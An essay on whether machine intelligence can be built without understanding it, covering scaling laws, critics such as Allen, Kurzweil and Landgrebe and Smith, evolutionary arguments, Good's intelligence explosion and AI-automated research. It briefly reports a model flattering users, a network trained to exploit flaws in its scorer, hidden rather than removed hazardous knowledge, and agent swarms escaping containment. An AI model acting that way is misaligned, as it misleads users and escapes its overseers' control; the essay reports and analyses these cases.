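Many people in the field say that trained neural networks are grown rather than designed. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, because a simple training procedure, like evolution, produces intricate mechanisms that nobody planned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted", and argue that knowing how to run the training does not mean knowing what it has produced. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He added, in a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

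Amodei's last claim goes too far. Bow-makers relied for thousands of years on weapons they could only partly explain, and Rocketdyne's engineers kept injectors for the F-1 because they had survived the bomb test. Trained networks are new in how much of the product nobody planned. Nobody chose any of the weights in Claude, whereas Rocketdyne's engineers drew every hole in the injector, even if they could not say why one pattern was stable.

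The opposing view is that builders don't need to understand the weights if they can predict the results that matter. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is the best-known case for it. For a well-designed family of networks, the loss follows a simple curve,

L = aC⁻ᵇ + c,

where *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that engineers fit to smaller networks. If each tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, a ten-thousandfold increase removes about a third. OpenAI fitted the curve to networks that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. It also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used similar curves to argue that the large models of the time had too many weights for the amount of text they trained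 on. They predicted that a network a quarter of the size of their largest, Gopher, would do better if it trained on about four times as much text with the same computing. They built it, named it Chinchilla, and it did.

These predictions were made before building, so they count as design, but they concern averages. The loss combines errors over a wide variety of text, and networks with different combinations of abilities can reach the same loss. The GPT-4 report describes a task on which networks had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task was to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. As in the cases Hayek described, the builders can explain the principle but learn the details only after building the network.

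Testing finds some of the detail, but not reliably. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* recounts that in summer 2026, swarms of agents built by leading companies broke out of containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing.

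Even when developers get the behaviour they trained for, they can be wrong about what produces it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined networks that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. The networks did badly on tests of that knowledge, as intended, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a network deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They expected its representations of those flaws to be active when the flaws were relevant, but found them active in every conversation.

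Surprises are more likely to be reported than successful predictions, so a list of cases can't show which is more common. The cases do suggest that builders can often predict a network's average performance before they train it. They have much less success predicting particular behaviours, and hardly any predicting the mechanisms behind them.

Goodfire wants to change this by bringing interpretability into training. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes present training as an open loop, like a heater without a thermostat. People set it up, let it run and inspect the result, and scaling curves help only "at the macroscale". In a closed loop, builders would watch what the network was learning and correct it along the way. The reflection training of Gurnee and colleagues is a small step towards this. They chose a change to the network's internal workings, predicted its effect, and observed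 both the change and the effect. They don't yet know whether the technique can instil anything more specific than a general habit of considering ethical principles.

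## What follows for building intelligence

Companies now sell trained networks that hold conversations, prove theorems and write software, although nobody can explain in detail how the networks do it. The best-known arguments about whether people can build machines as intelligent as themselves predate these networks, and several assume that the builders would first have to understand a mind. We can now check such assumptions against the networks that have been built.

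### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2045 machines would far exceed human intelligence and improve so fast that nobody could foresee the results, a point he calls the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that fast computers are not enough without the right software. They saw three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045, partly because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace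 Of Progress* (2011) applies this to the brain, whose structure Allen and Greaves thought was getting harder to understand as people learned more. Their key premise, which appears in *Existential risk from AI*, an online page of extracts and argument maps, is that nobody can write the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

They think duplicating a brain would not avoid the brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compare it to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

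In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied within days that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. The evidence so far is mixed. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still cannot simulate everything the worm does. But in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain into a very simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

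The third route, starting from scratch, worked best. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that AI research was speeding up. A year after their article, a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and researchers have been scaling up such networks ever since. None of these researchers had a deep theory of cognition, so the premise that understanding must come first looks wrong, at least for machines that can do a wide range of intellectual work.

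The brake may still be real. After ten years of work, biologists still cannot explain every gene in a minimal cell, and interpretability researchers can explain only a small part of what a network does. But the brake slows people trying to understand something, and builders turned out to need less understanding than Allen and Greaves thought. Their forecast also remains open, since 2045 is almost twenty years away. AI Impacts pointed out that their argument depends on rates of progress but describes them too loosely to show whether a particular goal will arrive by a particular date.

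### Kurzweil's reply from the genome

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen mainly with an argument he had made for years, that the design of the brain cannot contain more information than the genome. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes and estimated that a list of the brain's connections would take a million times as much. He attributed the difference to the genome specifying processes that begin with random connections and then organise themselves. The brain's structure is also repetitive. Kurzweil's favourite example was the cerebellum, where he counted some ten billion copies of one small circuit.

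The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that a genome is not a program for a brain, because what a gene does depends on the cells and surroundings in which it acts. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), Myers and Kurzweil agreed that nobody could work out the brain from the genome alone, but disagreed about whether the genome's size limits how complicated the brain's design can be.

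Kurzweil was largely right about that limit for the inherited part of the design, but his arithmetic was wrong. He said in 2010 that lossless compression reduces the genome from 800 million bytes to about 50 million. The best compression programs shorten it by only about a quarter. Fifty million bytes is defensible only as an estimate of how much of the genome does anything useful, and even then it is a little low.

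Kurzweil's argument shows that the inherited design of a brain is a size that software engineers routinely handle, which is a good answer to the objection that they would have to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. But it doesn't show how to find the design, which can be very hard even if the description is short.

Engineers have since built language models by writing a short training program and taking most of the remaining information from text, rather than from the genome or the brain. Kurzweil was right that a maker can specify processes instead of connections, but a language model needs far more outside data than his comparison with the genome suggests.

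### Whether a mind can be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim than Allen and Greaves. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that machines with human-level general intelligence are impossible for mathematical reasons, however long people work on them. In slightly condensed form, the argument runs:

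1. Such a machine would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No one can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it changes its own elements and boundaries, draws on a steady supply of energy that keeps it away from equilibrium, depends on its context, and magnifies small differences until its future is unpredictable. The weather and the stock market are examples, but having many parts is not enough to make a system complex in this sense. They compare building a mind to building a perpetual motion machine, and say that engineers will never match the general intelligence of even a crow. They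 also conclude that there will be no singularity. A machine trying to build its successor would at first need to persuade people to help, and they think that only a machine with human-level intelligence could do that.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in a review of the book, finds an ambiguity in the third step. "Emulating" a hurricane could mean modelling one particular storm well enough to predict where it will reach land, or producing a simulated storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Meteorologists can do the second even when they cannot do the first. Making a digital copy of one's own mind may require the first kind of emulation, but building a new intelligent machine requires only the second.

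Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings, but that a machine could do so only with models that nobody can make. Jonathan Simon replies that people predict hurricanes and stock market crashes poorly and get by with rough approximations. If that counts as coping, he argues, a machine can cope the same way, and if it doesn't, people cannot cope either.

Other critics attack the step from modelling to building. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, points out that programmers can write programs that alter themselves as they run. No general method predicts what every such program will do, yet computers run them without difficulty. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, holds that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only a practical impossibility with today's mathematics. Even that seems to concede too much about the step from modelling to building,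 because Landgrebe and Smith have to rule out every way of making an intelligent machine that does not copy a brain. Thompson's circuit is a small counterexample to the idea that builders need a predictive model, because it told the two tones apart even though no simulation reproduced its behaviour.

Evidence since 2022 has gone against some of their claims, including that machines would not master conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a language model at the same time and say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a certain character, people took it for the human 73% of the time. In the same year Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, when given a few facts about its opponent, was the more persuasive side in 64% of the online debates that had a clear winner. These short exchanges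 don't settle whether a machine could work with people for months, but they make it hard to treat conversation as mathematically impossible for machines.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) have published a second edition, and the summary on PhilPeople says that the core argument remains the same. Part of it still holds. Their claim about crows stands for life in the physical world, since no machine matches a crow at flying, finding food, avoiding predators and raising young. They are also right that it is very hard to predict what a particular complex system will do, as OpenAI found when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. This difficulty is a reason to expect trouble in controlling an artificial mind, but little reason to think that no one can build one.

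### The argument from evolution

People who expect machine intelligence often appeal to evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that flying machines were possible before anyone built one. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, so people can probably do the same before long.

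The claim that engineers can build intelligence because evolution produced it could mean two things. The first is that a problem solved by a blind process cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution itself on a fast enough computer.

Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and the history of life on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe them. So whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, any intelligent observers will find that it evolved on their own planet. Human evolution by itself therefore does not distinguish the two cases.

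How much this matters depends on an unsettled problem about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Looking then exactly cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

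Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the selection effect barely weakens the argument from evolution. If intelligence were common, there would be vastly more observers like us, so the assumption makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence is common, almost regardless of the other evidence. Many people think such a strong conclusion should not be so easy to reach.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we need evidence that is not distorted by the selection effect. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses later evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants have also become clever since their lineages separated from ours. So the steps from a simple nervous system to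 tool use are probably not extremely unlikely.

This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons could have been the lucky step. Their kind of intelligence may also not lead to ours, just as a chess program cannot be developed into a scientist. No other species has reached the human level, but that may be because the first one to do so takes over the planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence, read this way, is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But it rules out many of the ways that could be true, so it should make people somewhat more confident that machine intelligence can be built.

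Repeating evolution on a computer is a much less promising idea. They estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in animals at any one time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second it simulates. To run a billion years of this in one year, a computer would need

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

operations per second. The most powerful computer of the time managed 10¹⁶. They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ for different models of a neuron, although the figures they list imply about 10³⁴ at the low end. At the rate at which ordinary computers were improving, a century would have added only some fifteen zeros. They expected that engineers could save a great deal by selecting directly for intelligence, but could not say whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

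Engineers found a way that needed far less computation than this. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A year at the low figure of 10³⁴ operations per second would take about 3 × 10⁴¹, more than 10¹⁶ times as many. The claim that computers will soon be able to repeat evolution is still untested, but it no longer matters much.

Trained networks also provide evidence that is free of the selection effect. People would have been here to ask the question even if training networks on text had produced nothing of interest, so its success, unlike our own evolution, is some evidence that workable methods for general learning are fairly easy to find. This support is incomplete because the text came from people who could already reason, and learning to reason from their writing may be a much easier problem than the one evolution solved.

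### Jurvetson's choice

Even if engineers can use something like evolution to build a system, they may not like the result. In MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), the investor Steve Jurvetson argued that design and evolution lead to different kinds of complex systems and are hard to combine. Designed systems are predictable and efficient, and people can reuse their parts because they understand them. But they break easily, and he thought they had solved only simple problems. Evolved systems are robust and can become more complex than what produced them, but their parts are hard to understand, a problem he called "subsystem inscrutability". Someone who directs the evolution of a system may know exactly how the process works without knowing how the resulting system works.

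Jurvetson's example was a number-sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis had evolved. It sorted well, but nobody could follow its code. Jurvetson thought that taking it apart would have taught Hillis little about evolved systems in general. He predicted that an evolved artificial intelligence would be alien, and that understanding it might take as much effort as people were putting into understanding the human brain.

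Jurvetson made his prediction about effort before anyone had trained a large language model, and it has held up well. He was too pessimistic about what interpretability research could find. Researchers have since traced some answers through a network and changed them by changing its features. In 2022 DeepMind also did something close to what he had thought hopeless, which was moving a part from one evolved system to another without first understanding how the parts connect. To build a system called Flamingo, its engineers took a network trained on images and another trained on text, left both almost untouched, and trained new layers to pass information between them. They needed a test of whether the combination worked, but they didn't need to know what either network's internal signals meant.

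Design and selection have proved easier to combine than Jurvetson feared, but combining them has not given engineers the control he associated with design. That lack of control matters more once systems built this way start to build other systems.

### When the product becomes a builder

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took up that possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those could do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that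 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument gives a reason to expect a first improvement, but the later ones need not be as large. Suppose that one number could measure how good a builder is at designing minds, and that a builder at level *b* can make a machine at level

c × bʳ.

Start with human builders at level 1 and let *c* be 2, so that the first machine is at level 2. If *r* is 1, the following machines are at 4, 8 and 16, and so on without limit. If *r* is 1.5, the second is at 5.7 and the third at 27. But if *r* is 0.5, they are at 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. Every machine in it builds a better one, yet there is no explosion. (Nobody has such a measure of intelligence, so the example shows only what the argument leaves open.)

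In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad names Good among the early defenders of the idea, but doubts that growth would keep its pace, partly because good ideas tend to become harder to find. The standard example is computer chips. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping up the usual rate of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This version of the complexity brake does not depend on anyone understanding the brain. But an industry can keep improving despite it by adding researchers, and machines that do research would be a way to add very many.

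A loop of machines building machines also needs something to make each round an improvement. Generating text and training a successor on it is not enough, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show. Let *Q* be the probabilities that a model assigns to possible texts, and train a successor *R* only to predict texts that the model has produced. The successor's average loss is

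H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term, the entropy of *Q*, is fixed. The second measures how much *R* differs from *Q*, and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible result of this training is therefore an exact copy of the old model.

In practice the copy is inexact, because the successor learns from only a limited number of samples. We can measure the variety of outputs as the chance that two random outputs differ. In a simple version where each generation adopts the frequencies in *N* samples from the last, variety falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* each generation. With 100 samples per generation, only about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations. Rare outputs disappear, and eventually only one output remains.

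Information from outside can prevent this, even if its share shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes in a share of outside data at each step. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's original error shrinks toward zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains.

The outside influence does not have to be data. A program that plays chess against itself generates all its own games, but the rules determine who wins. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a clock measures whether rewritten code runs faster. AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve both had such a test, so they are not counterexamples. Zenil and colleagues warn that when the same model makes the proposals, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score may mean only that the model's proposals match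 its own judgments more closely. They do not claim that progress is impossible under those conditions.

The calculation is sound, but it applies to few of the systems that companies build, because companies already train models on tasks with outside tests. According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, which means constructing explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. A neural network that does this meets the condition. Zenil and colleagues say that leading systems such as Fable and Astra have begun to work this way, so the condition is less of an obstacle than the subtitle suggests.

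They make a more serious point about where tests come from. Chess has fixed scoring, but to become more intelligent in general, a machine must do well at tasks no one has written a test for. In an unfamiliar part of science, a researcher has to decide what to measure and which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. If the machine also designs its own tests, there still has to be a way to find out when those tests are wrong. Models can now produce proposals with little effort, so more of the work lies in deciding which ones are good.

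### The record of AI doing AI research

AI systems have already improved their own production a little. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train the Gemini models by 1%. Halving the time would take about 69 successive reductions of that size.

Anthropic tried to measure the wider effect in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace.

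These figures are Anthropic's own, and no outside group has a comparable view of its work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, which comes close to what Zenil and colleagues warn about, a model judging a model's work. The figure could still be right, but a model might well classify something as leadership that an outside researcher would not.

Machines can do a large share of the work without changing its pace much. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, machines would have to do half of the work instantly. The real relationship is less tidy, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and because some research has to wait for experiments to run. But the calculation shows why Claude's share of the work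 can rise rapidly without a similar rise in pace soon after.

The early effects of automation are therefore weak evidence about whether Good's explosion will follow. That depends on how much a speedup in research helps produce systems that speed it up again, and on whether these gains outpace the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Cunningham and colleagues discussed such feedback loops in September 2026.

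An independent test suggests that engineering is easier to automate than the rest of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

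Two cases are very few, and researchers who already have their own answer to a question may be hard to satisfy. Still, the outcome fits what Zenil and colleagues say about tests. An agent finds out within minutes whether its code runs, but it has no such check for whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer is worth having, and people had to judge both.
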